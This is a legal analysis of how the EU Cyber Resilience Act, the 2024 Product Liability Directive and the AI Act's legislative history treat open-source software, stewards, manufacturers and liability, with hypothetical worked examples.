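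The Act is less clear about charities. Suppose that NLnet Labs charges slightly more than its costs for support one year and spends the surplus on programming. Under recital 15, the price is a sign of commercial activity. Under recital 18, the "development" of open-source software by a non-profit is not commercial if all earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. The better argument is that the charity's activity is not commercial, though this rests on a recital. A strict reader could object that recital 18 protects only development, since it separates development from supply. But developing software without supplying it was never commercial, so on that reading the sentence would have no effect.

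The law does not apply to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for. To determine who is responsible, OpenSSF advises looking at who publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases, not just who has access to the repository. Recital 20 keeps the protection that Parliament's draft gave to package indexes and hosting sites.

### Does it have a steward?

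Under Article 3(14), a steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically provides sustained support for the development of specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities" and ensures their viability. Because a steward must be a legal person, a company can be one but an individual maintainer cannot, however widely people use the project. If a bank publishes an internal tool, earns nothing from it and continues to support it for manufacturers that have built it into their products, the bank may be its steward.

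Under Recital 19, a component is "intended for commercial activities" where manufacturers that use it regularly contribute code or money to it, whatever its programmers privately wish. Parliament's draft had treated regular company contributions as possible signs of a commercial project, but they now help to show that the organisation behind the project is a steward.

Sustained support includes hosting code, running a platform for developers, governing a project and steering its development. A general hosting site such as GitHub does some of this, but it would hardly meet the rest of the definition for every project it hosts, since it does not aim to keep each one viable.

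According to OpenSSF, a foundation that starts to monetise a program becomes its manufacturer from the moment it places the program on the market, but not for earlier versions it supported as a steward. A foundation can also be the steward of a free edition and the manufacturer of a paid one. If nobody supplies a program commercially and no organisation qualifies as its steward, nobody has duties under the act for that program on its own. This is often the case for a package that one person publishes for free.

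### The steward's three duties

A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, in some cases, report attacks. These duties are all in Article 24.

A steward must document, in a way that others can verify, a policy that encourages developers to build secure software and handle vulnerabilities well. The policy must cover how developers document and fix flaws, and encourage them to report vulnerabilities voluntarily and share what they learn with the open-source community. In the draft that Bert Hubert criticised in 2023, stewards would have had to fix flaws and test security themselves. Under the final text, developers do that work, and no provision requires a steward to write a patch.

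OpenSSF suggests that a policy should at least identify the projects it covers and give a contact for reporting flaws, preferably in private. Many projects already publish this in a security.md file. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, objects that the law assumes a steward imposes policies on a project, whereas many projects write their own and rely on the steward for coordination and infrastructure. Article 24 leaves some room for this, because the policy must take account of the steward's "specific nature" and its legal and organisational arrangements. A foundation could probably meet the duty with a short common policy that refers to each project's own rules.

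Market surveillance authorities can ask a steward to help reduce the risks from an open-source product. On a reasoned request, the steward must also give the authority its policy documents in a language the authority easily understands. OpenSSF concludes that authorities may not demand a CE mark, a product risk assessment or a list of components from a steward. Its parent, the Linux Foundation, expects some of its own bodies to be stewards, so it has an interest in a narrow reading, but the Act's text supports that reading on documents. The general duty to cooperate does not specify what help a steward must give, and an authority could reasonably ask for technical help with a particular flaw.

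The reporting duty depends on what the steward actually does:

- A steward involved in developing a product must report vulnerabilities in it that attackers are exploiting.
- A steward that provides servers or other systems for development must report severe security incidents that affect those systems, and must inform users.
- A steward that only handles governance, trademarks, donations or events has nothing to report.

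OpenSSF's overview also lists a duty to inform users when attackers exploit a vulnerability, but Article 24(3) applies that duty only to incidents on the steward's own systems.

### Orders without fines

An authority that finds a steward in breach of Article 24 must require it to take corrective action, and the steward must comply. For example, an authority might order a foundation to write the missing policy or publish a working contact address. Authorities can have unsafe products withdrawn or recalled only if those products are on the market. An unmonetised library is not, so in practice they would use this power against the company that sells a device containing the library.

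As in the proposal, manufacturers face maximum fines of €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 64(10) exempts stewards from fines for "any infringement" of the act. Under recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties on them either. The recitals do not separately explain this, but recital 19 calls for a "light-touch and tailor-made" regime suited to the nature of these organisations. A fine on a foundation would also come out of the money that pays for servers and security work.

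The exemption originally contained a mistake. It covered fines under paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64, but the fines for failing to report attacks are in paragraph 2. Read literally, it left stewards exposed to the act's highest fines for the one duty they share with manufacturers. The same provision excuses small manufacturers from fines for a late first warning, which made no sense under the original wording because those fines are also in paragraph 2.

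In the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), its legal service treated the original reference as an obvious error in all language versions and changed it to "paragraphs 2 to 9". The Official Journal published the change on 2 July 2025 as the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025). Some copies of the act still have the old wording.

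An authority therefore has little leverage over a steward that ignores an order. It can publicise the matter, and companies may stop trusting the foundation's projects, but it cannot fine the steward. The EU's product liability rules separately cover compensation for people who suffer damage.

### The manufacturer's duties

Article 24, on stewards, has three paragraphs, while Article 13, on manufacturers, has 25. Besides the usual steps towards the CE mark, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks and design the product to meet the requirements in Annex I. It must then handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release.

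The final text also addresses some of the concerns open-source developers had raised about the proposal. Manufacturers may keep public archives of old versions if they warn users about the risks. A security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose does not count as a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. A manufacturer may fix flaws in only the latest version if users can get that version free of charge and without other added costs.

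For open source, the most important provisions are Article 13(5) and (6). Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds in other people's components, including free ones that are not on the market. Recital 34 lists possible checks:

- whether the component carries the CE mark
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list known vulnerabilities in it
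- whether further security tests reveal problems

How much a manufacturer must check a component depends on the risk. The manufacturer cannot rely on a CE mark for an unmonetised library, because nobody has had to assess the library and its steward is not allowed to affix the mark. The manufacturer has to look at the library's update history and vulnerability databases, or test the code.

Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must send the code or documentation upstream.

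Article 13(6) does not require maintainers to accept a manufacturer's fix. The manufacturer need not write one for the upstream project if it solves the problem another way, such as by removing the component. The article also sets no deadline and no rule on the code's licence, so a maintainer may receive a patch that the project cannot immediately use.

Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, a formal record of the components in a product. National authorities can request these records for certain product categories and use them, in anonymous and aggregated form, to work out which open-source components Europe depends on most.

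### The reporting clock

Article 14 requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's laboratory demonstration does not qualify. An incident is severe if it threatens the security of sensitive or important data or functions, or could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems. A break-in at the server that distributes updates would be an example.

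The manufacturer reports through ENISA's online platform. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, normally in the country where the manufacturer takes most of its security decisions. The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Suppose that a company learns at 10:00 on Friday 9 October 2026 that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its home routers:

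1. By 10:00 on Saturday 10 October, it must send an early warning and list the member states where it knows the router is available. Article 14 makes no exception for weekends.
2. By 10:00 on Monday 12 October, 72 hours after it became aware, it must send a fuller notification about the flaw, the attack and any steps that users can take.
3. On Tuesday 20 October it releases an update. It then has 14 days, until 3 November, to send a final report on the flaw's severity and impact and on the update.

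The last deadline, of 14 days, starts only when the update or another protective measure becomes available, although the CSIRT can ask for an interim report before then. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, so a company that sent that notification on 12 October would have until 12 November. In both cases, the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

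GitHub had feared that early reports would spread knowledge of unpatched flaws. The final law partly addresses this concern. In exceptional circumstances, the CSIRT that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries, and in some cases ENISA initially receives only general information. However, the authorities still learn of flaws before a fix exists, which GitHub had objected to.

### When stewards must begin to report

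Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, even for products sold before that date. They need not report attacks they already knew about by then, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (updated 15 October 2026). The start date for stewards has been less clear.

Under Article 71(2), the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, except for Article 14 and the chapter on the bodies that assess products, which apply earlier. Article 14 imposes reporting duties only on manufacturers. Article 24(3) extends some of these duties to stewards, but because Article 24 is not among the exceptions, stewards' duty to report begins on 11 December 2027, together with their other duties.

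ENISA has stated expressly that stewards' reporting obligations begin on 11 December 2027, and OpenSSF reports that the Commission has confirmed this date in its guidance. The Commission's web page about reporting mentions only manufacturers in connection with September 2026. There is some evidence that stewards must also report from September 2026. Under recital 126, "the reporting obligations" should apply from then, without any limit to manufacturers, but a recital cannot change an article. ENISA's July 2026 factsheet, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, mentions stewards just after the September date and gives no separate start for them, but it predates ENISA's express statement.

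The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is not binding, but authorities are likely to follow it, according to the law firm Jones Day's note *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Article 71(2) is worded clearly enough that a court would probably agree with the guidance. As of December 2026, then, a foundation has no duty to report as a steward, but it must report for any product of which it is the manufacturer. It cannot yet report voluntarily through ENISA's platform, because the agency plans to add that function later.

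The Act's drafting leaves a small gap in the deadlines for stewards. Article 24(3) refers to the paragraphs of Article 14 that create the duty to notify, but not to those that set the 24-hour and 72-hour limits. ENISA applies the same limits to stewards, which is the sensible reading because the paragraphs that set them only describe how to make the notification.

### Voluntary attestation

If a thousand companies use the same free library, each has to examine it under Article 13(5). They could share this work under Article 25, which lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the act's requirements. A manufacturer could then use the resulting security attestation in its own checks.

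Article 25 authorises the Commission to create such a programme but does not oblige it to, and sets no deadline. The Commission would act through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two months. The Commission has this power for five years from 10 December 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

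An attestation also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because Article 27 does not give it a presumption of compliance. A manufacturer could present an attestation as evidence of due diligence, but it would remain responsible for its product and could not treat the component as legally compliant because of the attestation alone.

It is also unclear who would want to sign an attestation. Recital 21 suggests that manufacturers, users and public administrations could start or pay for one, which would spare volunteers the cost. OpenSSF advises stewards never to attest compliance on behalf of downstream users, because this would turn non-profits into guarantors for companies. That objection is stronger when the foundation itself vouches for the code than when a group of manufacturers hires an independent assessor and the foundation only supplies information.

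### A logging library, before and after an attack

Suppose Ana maintains a free logging library in her spare time. A Brussels foundation hosts the code and the servers that build each release, and holds the trademark. Several companies contribute money every year, and one of them sells a heating controller that contains the library. It is early 2028, so the whole act applies.

Ana is not a manufacturer, because she does not monetise the library, and as an individual she cannot be a steward. The foundation is a steward because it gives sustained support to software that companies regularly fund and use in their products. The company is the manufacturer of the controller, including the library inside it.

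Before an attack, Ana has no duties under the act. The foundation may ask her to follow its security policy as a condition of hosting, but that is a private arrangement between them. The foundation must have the policy in place, be able to show it to an authority and, because it runs the build servers, be ready to report a severe incident on them.

The company must include the library in its risk assessment and its bill of materials. It should check whether Ana releases security updates regularly and whether vulnerability databases list open flaws in it. If a controller failure could leave homes without heating, testing the library would also be prudent.

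In January one of the company's testers finds a flaw in the library. There is no sign that anyone has exploited it, so the reporting deadlines do not apply. Article 13(6) still requires the company to tell Ana or the foundation, repair the controller and send them any patch it has written. Ana may accept the patch, rewrite it or reject it. The foundation's policy should help her deal with the report, but the foundation does not have to produce a fix.

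At 09:00 on 7 March 2028 the company receives reliable evidence that attackers are using another flaw in the library to take over its controllers. It must send the early warning by 09:00 on 8 March and the fuller notification by 09:00 on 10 March. If it releases an update on 14 March, the final report is due by 28 March. It must also inform its customers, notify Ana or the foundation of the flaw and share any fix it writes.

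Other companies may include the same library in their products. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the maker of the final product must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once it confirms that its product is affected. A company whose door lock contains the library but never calls the faulty function would have a good argument for not reporting. One flaw in a popular library could still lead to hundreds of notifications.

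The foundation's reporting duties depend on the work it does. If it only hosts the code and builds the releases, it does not have to report the exploited flaw. If it employs an engineer who works on the library, it is involved in development and must report the flaw, with its own deadline running from when it learns of the attack. If the attackers had instead broken into its build servers and inserted malicious code into a release, it would have to report a severe incident and warn users, regardless of who wrote the library.

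Ana still has no legal duty. She may notify the authorities voluntarily, and under Article 15 doing so creates no new obligations for her. She breaks no rule if she goes on holiday and releases nothing for a month. The company cannot wait for her, because it has to deal with vulnerabilities in its whole product, including the parts it did not write. If she gives up the project, the company must maintain its copy, replace the library or help someone else take over.

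The penalties differ in the same way. If the company ignores the flaw, it risks the highest fines in the act, while the foundation risks an order to correct its policy or reporting.

If Ana began to sell an extended edition of the library, she would become the manufacturer of that edition, with duties that include a risk assessment, the CE mark and, in most cases, five years of support. Because her business would be very small, authorities could not fine her for missing the 24-hour deadline. They could fine her for other breaches but would have to take her size into account. Her free edition might also fall under the act if it served mainly to attract buyers for the paid one.

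## Liability for damage caused by open-source software under the 2024 Product Liability Directive

If attackers exploit a flaw in a heating controller and start a fire, an authority may fine the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the family whose house burned down gets none of that money. To get compensation, they have to sue, and the main EU rules for such claims are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

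Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority can fine a manufacturer for failing to report an attack even if nobody suffers harm. The Product Liability Directive allows courts to order compensation for harm, and a manufacturer can be liable despite having taken all reasonable care. The Act also obliges manufacturers to provide security updates. The Directive does not, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary update and did not cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when it was sold.

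### Software, damage and defects

The 1985 directive left it uncertain whether software was a product. The 2024 directive includes software in its definition of a product, and recital 13 mentions AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, giving e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. This is awkward for open source because projects publish their work as source code. The same recital describes software as causing damage "through its execution", so the most likely reading is that a running program is a product but the text of its code is not.

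Only people can claim, not companies or public bodies. They can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the defective product itself or things used only for work, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. The Commission's first draft ruled out only data used exclusively for work, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. A freelancer who kept household and business accounts in one file could have claimed for losing it under that draft, but cannot under the final text. However, claimants no longer bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, as Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small software businesses.

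The directive does not allow claims for financial loss alone, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so much of the harm from flawed components falls outside it. A ministry, for example, could not use it to recover the cost of protecting its networks from a flaw like Log4Shell.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming an attacker who exploited a flaw, but a court may reduce it if the injured person negligently failed to install an update.

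### Proving the case

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With software this can be very difficult, because the manufacturer holds the code and the test results. The directive eases the burden in several ways:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
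- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Where a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

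The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. Under the same recital, claimants can benefit from the presumptions without explaining how an AI system works.

Because of the presumption about safety rules, a manufacturer's breach of regulatory duties can help a victim in court. If a door lock's manufacturer ignored a security requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act and burglars opened the lock through that weakness, the owner could probably use the breach as evidence of a defect. However, a CE mark does not protect a manufacturer from liability.

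### The open-source exclusion

Article 2(2) of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is binding because it is in an article, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on unmonetised software is only in a recital.

However, the directive again explains "commercial activity" only in a recital. Under recital 14, contributing to open-source software or publishing it on an open repository does not in itself amount to supplying the market. Charging for the software is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. The recital adds, rather circularly, that the supply of open-source software by non-profit organisations does not in principle count as business unless it occurs in the course of a commercial activity.

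Recital 14 does not mention paid support or donations, which the Cyber Resilience Act covers in some detail. A charity that sells support, such as NLnet Labs, therefore has less guidance on compensation claims than on regulatory duties. A court might well apply the Cyber Resilience Act's tests, since both laws rely on the concept of commercial activity, but it does not have to.

The word "or" in Article 2(2) causes another difficulty because, read literally, the exclusion would cover a program that volunteers wrote in their spare time and a company then sold. Recital 14 supports the opposite reading, since it applies the directive whenever someone supplies software for a price.

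The directive has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's open-source software steward. It does not make a foundation liable for merely hosting a project, but a foundation that sells a program under its own name counts as a manufacturer.

### When a company builds in free software

A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by any defective component it integrates into its product. Normally the component's manufacturer is liable as well, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. According to recital 15, if a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells, the injured person can hold the company liable but not the software's developers, because they did not place the software on the market.

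The company also has little chance of recovering the loss. Article 14 lets a business that has compensated a victim seek reimbursement from others who are liable under the directive, and the developers are not. The company could try to sue them under ordinary national law, but the code's licence disclaims all warranties.

Developers who charge for a component are liable to the injured person, and the company that used their component can try to recover its payment from them. Under Article 12(2), developers that are micro or small enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover, may agree with the company in advance that it will not seek reimbursement. These developers remain liable to the injured person, because no contract can limit that liability.

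Despite the exclusion, volunteers can still be liable under national law on other grounds, such as negligence, because Article 2(4) preserves those claims. An injured person who never accepted the licence would not normally be bound by its disclaimer. But the claimant would have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions, and a court may hesitate to find that someone who gave away general-purpose code owed a duty of care to a stranger.

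### Example: an image library in an eye laser

Jonas maintains a free image-processing library in his spare time and earns nothing from it. A Munich company uses it in a surgical laser, which it starts selling in 2027. At one unusual camera resolution, a rounding error in the library shifts the image by half a millimetre. The laser burns the wrong spot, and a patient loses part of the sight in one eye.

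The patient sues the company and shows the court her medical records and the settings used in the operation. The court orders the company to disclose its test results. If the case is still too complex for her to prove fully, she only has to show that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives innovative medical devices as an example of this complexity.

The company cannot defend itself by pointing out that the error was in someone else's code. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, but that defence depends on what was knowable, not on what the company knew, and testing at every resolution the camera supports would have revealed the shift. The company must pay her medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain as far as German law allows. The clinic cannot use the directive to claim for cancelled operations.

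Jonas owes her nothing under the directive. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, singled out the directive's open-source exclusion in a presentation on the draft German law. Device makers therefore have to test free components themselves or buy insurance against their faults.

The patient could also sue Jonas if he ran a one-person business and had sold the company a licence for €2,000. The company could then try to recover far more than his fee from him, unless it had waived its right to do so. He would have a defence if the fault was in the laser's design, for example because the company had used the library against its instructions.

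Suppose instead that the company discovered the error and released a correction that the clinic never installed. Under recital 51, the company should not be liable for a missing security update when the product's owner failed to install the one supplied. The company might still be liable here, because the laser was already defective when it went on sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply, since medical devices have their own safety rules. Under those rules, an authority could order a recall before anyone was hurt. A court must take a recall into account, but the recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

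### What open-source groups asked for

The Cyber Resilience Act was the foundations' main concern. Dirk-Willem van Gulik, the Apache Software Foundation's head of public affairs, wrote in *Update on EU Software Regulation* that Apache and many other organisations had raised concerns about both that act and the Product Liability Directive. He warned that the new rules would override most of the disclaimers in open-source licences. He credited the lobbying with successes in the Cyber Resilience Act, including the steward category, but with no particular change to the Directive.

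Debian's developers voted in December 2023 for a public statement on the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. They objected that a project like theirs could not tell which software was commercial, because it does not track who employs or pays the developers whose programs it distributes. The final directive largely meets this objection for Debian itself, since a volunteer project that gives its system away is not supplying it commercially, even if some of the programs in it were written by paid developers.

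The directive does less for the small sellers whom Debian also wanted to protect. A technician who sells second-hand computers with Debian installed acts commercially. If a fault in the operating system destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer could argue that installing it had made the technician the computer's manufacturer. The courts would have to decide whether installing an operating system changes a computer enough for that.

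It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to the directive's exclusion of non-commercial open-source software. The Commission's 2022 proposal already contained the exclusion, though only in a recital. During the negotiations, legislators moved it into an article and added an explanation of who is liable when a company builds free code into its product. Both changes suited the foundations, but also anyone else who wanted a clear rule.

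### National laws in December 2026

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Its original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026, corrected this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

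The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, so for some years many claims over software already in use will still raise the question of whether software is a product.

Many governments were late in transposing the directive. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In October, Germany's parliament passed a law that contains the open-source exclusion and applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky.

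The EU's Court of Justice has held that an injured person cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. In countries that have not yet passed a law implementing the directive, judges will have to apply the existing rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Victims who lose out because of the delay may be able to sue the state.

Member states may depart from the directive only where it allows them to, so they cannot narrow the open-source exclusion or extend it to commercial suppliers. However, Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish draft laws set a lower threshold for easing the burden of proof in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

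### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and harm from open models

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law for harm caused by AI systems, including losses that product liability does not cover, such as those from discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

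Parliament is divided over whether to revive the AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act, however, is mainly a regulatory law, and its fines do not compensate people who are harmed.

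Whether someone harmed by a freely downloadable AI model can claim under the directive depends largely on how the model reached them. If a company builds the model into a medical app and the app's advice injures a user, the company is liable, just as it would be for a faulty image library. If the user downloads the same model from a volunteer project and runs it at home, the directive's open-source exclusion applies and the user can claim only under national law.

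Companies release many downloadable AI models, some under licences that restrict their use. Models with such licences do not meet the directive's description of free and open-source software, so the exclusion does not cover them. A company that released one in the course of its business may be liable, even if the model was free. However, the directive does not mention model weights, and a company could argue that they are information rather than a product until somebody builds a working system around them.

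Someone who removes a model's safeguards and distributes the altered version commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability if the change is substantial. If they release it anonymously and for free, the victim may have nobody to sue. Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot obtain compensation from anyone.

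## The campaign for open-source exemptions in the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act regulates the supply of AI systems, while the Product Liability Directive determines who pays after one has harmed someone. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any provision on open source.

The omission mattered little at first, because the Commission wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, rather than the underlying models. Someone who supplied a system free of charge could count as a provider, so a volunteer who published a finished program for ranking applicants might have had duties if the supply was considered commercial. A volunteer who published a language model had no duties, and if a company later used that model to rank applicants, the duties fell on the company.

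### General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts

In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of tasks. Its definition covered systems on the market "including in the form of open source software", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

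Alex Engler gave an early warning in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) that the Council's draft would require people who published a general-purpose model to manage its risks, govern its training data, document it, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, even if nobody had yet used it for anything sensitive. The draft exempted models that served only research, but Engler pointed out that open-source developers want others to build things with their work. The draft also exempted developers who banned misuse and prevented it, but they cannot prevent it once strangers have downloaded a model.

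Engler also feared that a company blamed for a disaster would sue the volunteers whose model it had used. This part of his argument was weaker because open licences include a no-warranty clause. That clause does not bind regulators, however, so the concern about the new duties was well founded. Google is a general donor to Brookings, but Engler's main argument was that the rules would strengthen large technology companies.

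The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position still covered open-source systems, but the requirements would take effect only after the Commission had set out in further legislation how to apply them.

### Who campaigned

GitHub had followed the AI Act since 2021, according to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, and its chief executive spoke in Brussels in favour of an exemption for developers. Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the company, traced its interest in EU law to the 2019 copyright directive, which he called a "wake-up call" in Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*. Legislators had eventually exempted open-source hosting sites from a duty to filter uploads.

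GitHub's main allies were organisations that made or shared AI models and data:

- Hugging Face, a company with its largest office in Paris, hosted more than 250,000 models by mid-2023.
- EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to build a large language model that anyone could use, and worked for nearly three years without any legal form.
- LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, publishes large collections of images with captions, on which others train image generators.
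- Creative Commons writes the licences under which many people share texts and pictures.
- Open Future is a European think tank that works on open access to digital resources.

The software foundations were much less visible. Of the twelve signatories of the April 2023 letter on the Cyber Resilience Act, only OpenForum Europe also signed that month's letter on the AI Act, and none signed the longer policy paper in July. The foundations may have been occupied with the Cyber Resilience Act. They also had less at stake, because they mostly hosted software, while the dispute over the AI Act was increasingly about models.

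### The letter of April 2023

Parliament was the first institution to draft an exemption. Under its text of 23 March 2023, the law would not apply to free and open-source "AI components" unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk or prohibited system, or a system with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. The exemption did not cover the general-purpose models that a new Article 28b would regulate.

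In Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, eight organisations asked four members of Parliament, including the two rapporteurs, to delete that last restriction. The signatories were the six campaigners above, along with OpenForum Europe and Wikimedia. They accepted that the law should cover commercial and high-risk open-source systems, and called much of the draft "well-reasoned".

The signatories' main example was 16 EleutherAI language models. EleutherAI had published 154 snapshots of each model from different stages of training, so that researchers could study how it developed. The signatories calculated that Article 28b would require nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database. This worst case treated every snapshot as a separate model, and an authority might well have accepted 16 entries.

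Parliament did not remove the restriction. Its committees approved their text on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

### The Parliament text of June 2023

The amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the Official Journal, used the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b imposed the same duties on all providers of such models, including those who released them under open licences. Before release, a provider would have to:

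- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy
- check the training data for suitability and bias
- test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity
- follow standards on energy use, once these existed
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

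Providers would also have to keep the documentation for ten years. Further rules would apply to models that generate text, images, audio or video, including a requirement to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

The text contradicted itself on open source. Under recital 12b, publishing a component on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market, and Article 28b applied only to models placed on the market or put into service. A volunteer who uploaded a model might therefore have had no duties. Yet Article 28b expressly included open-source models, and Article 2 denied them the exemption. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* noted the contradiction in May 2023, and *Grassroots innovation in open models*, from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised the same problem. Since articles prevail over recitals,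 a cautious developer would have had to assume that the duties applied.

Recital 12b also repeated the list of signs of commercial activity from the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, which software charities were then opposing. Parliament added an exception for sales between very small businesses. The AI campaigners did not object to the list, and in July they described the recitals as helpful.

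### The policy paper of July 2023

On 26 July 2023, after each institution had settled its position, the six main campaigners, including EleutherAI, published a joint policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They wanted the AI Act to exempt non-commercial supply and collaborative development and to place duties on the companies that build products, principles they saw in the drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. This overstated how well the drafts protected open source. A week earlier, Parliament's industry committee had approved a version of the Cyber Resilience Act under which the way a project was developed could make it count as commercial, as GitHub itself had complained.

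The paper had five recommendations:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament used without explaining it.
2. Make clear that developing open-source components together, and publishing them in repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Support the AI Office that Parliament wanted to create, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the exemption for research.
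5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models, with the heaviest reserved for some of them.

The fourth recommendation was about public demonstrations, which researchers use to let people without programming skills look for faults in a model. Hugging Face hosted 50,000 of them. Parliament had excluded real-world testing because civil society groups feared that companies or public bodies would test AI on people without legal safeguards and call it research. The campaigners acknowledged this purpose but considered the exclusion too broad.

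The campaigners gave their most detailed reasoning for the fifth recommendation. They considered a quality management system the biggest obstacle, because it usually requires a definite final product and staff who know the law. They also asked who in a loose group of volunteers would keep documents for ten years, and how a project could measure its energy use on someone else's computing cluster.

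Some of these objections relied on a strict reading of Article 28b, which mentioned independent experts only as one possible way to check a model and allowed providers to "experiment" with quality management. The objection to keeping records for ten years was harder to answer, because a group with no legal form may not exist for that long.

The campaigners proposed that every foundation model on the market should meet the requirements on risk assessment, data governance and documentation, along with the extra rules for generative AI. The other duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* states that open approaches should not make the use of AI "fully exempt".

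### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules for models

By October 2023 negotiators from Parliament and the Council were discussing a tiered scheme, with some duties for all foundation models and more for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed the scheme, and a technical meeting on 10 November broke down.

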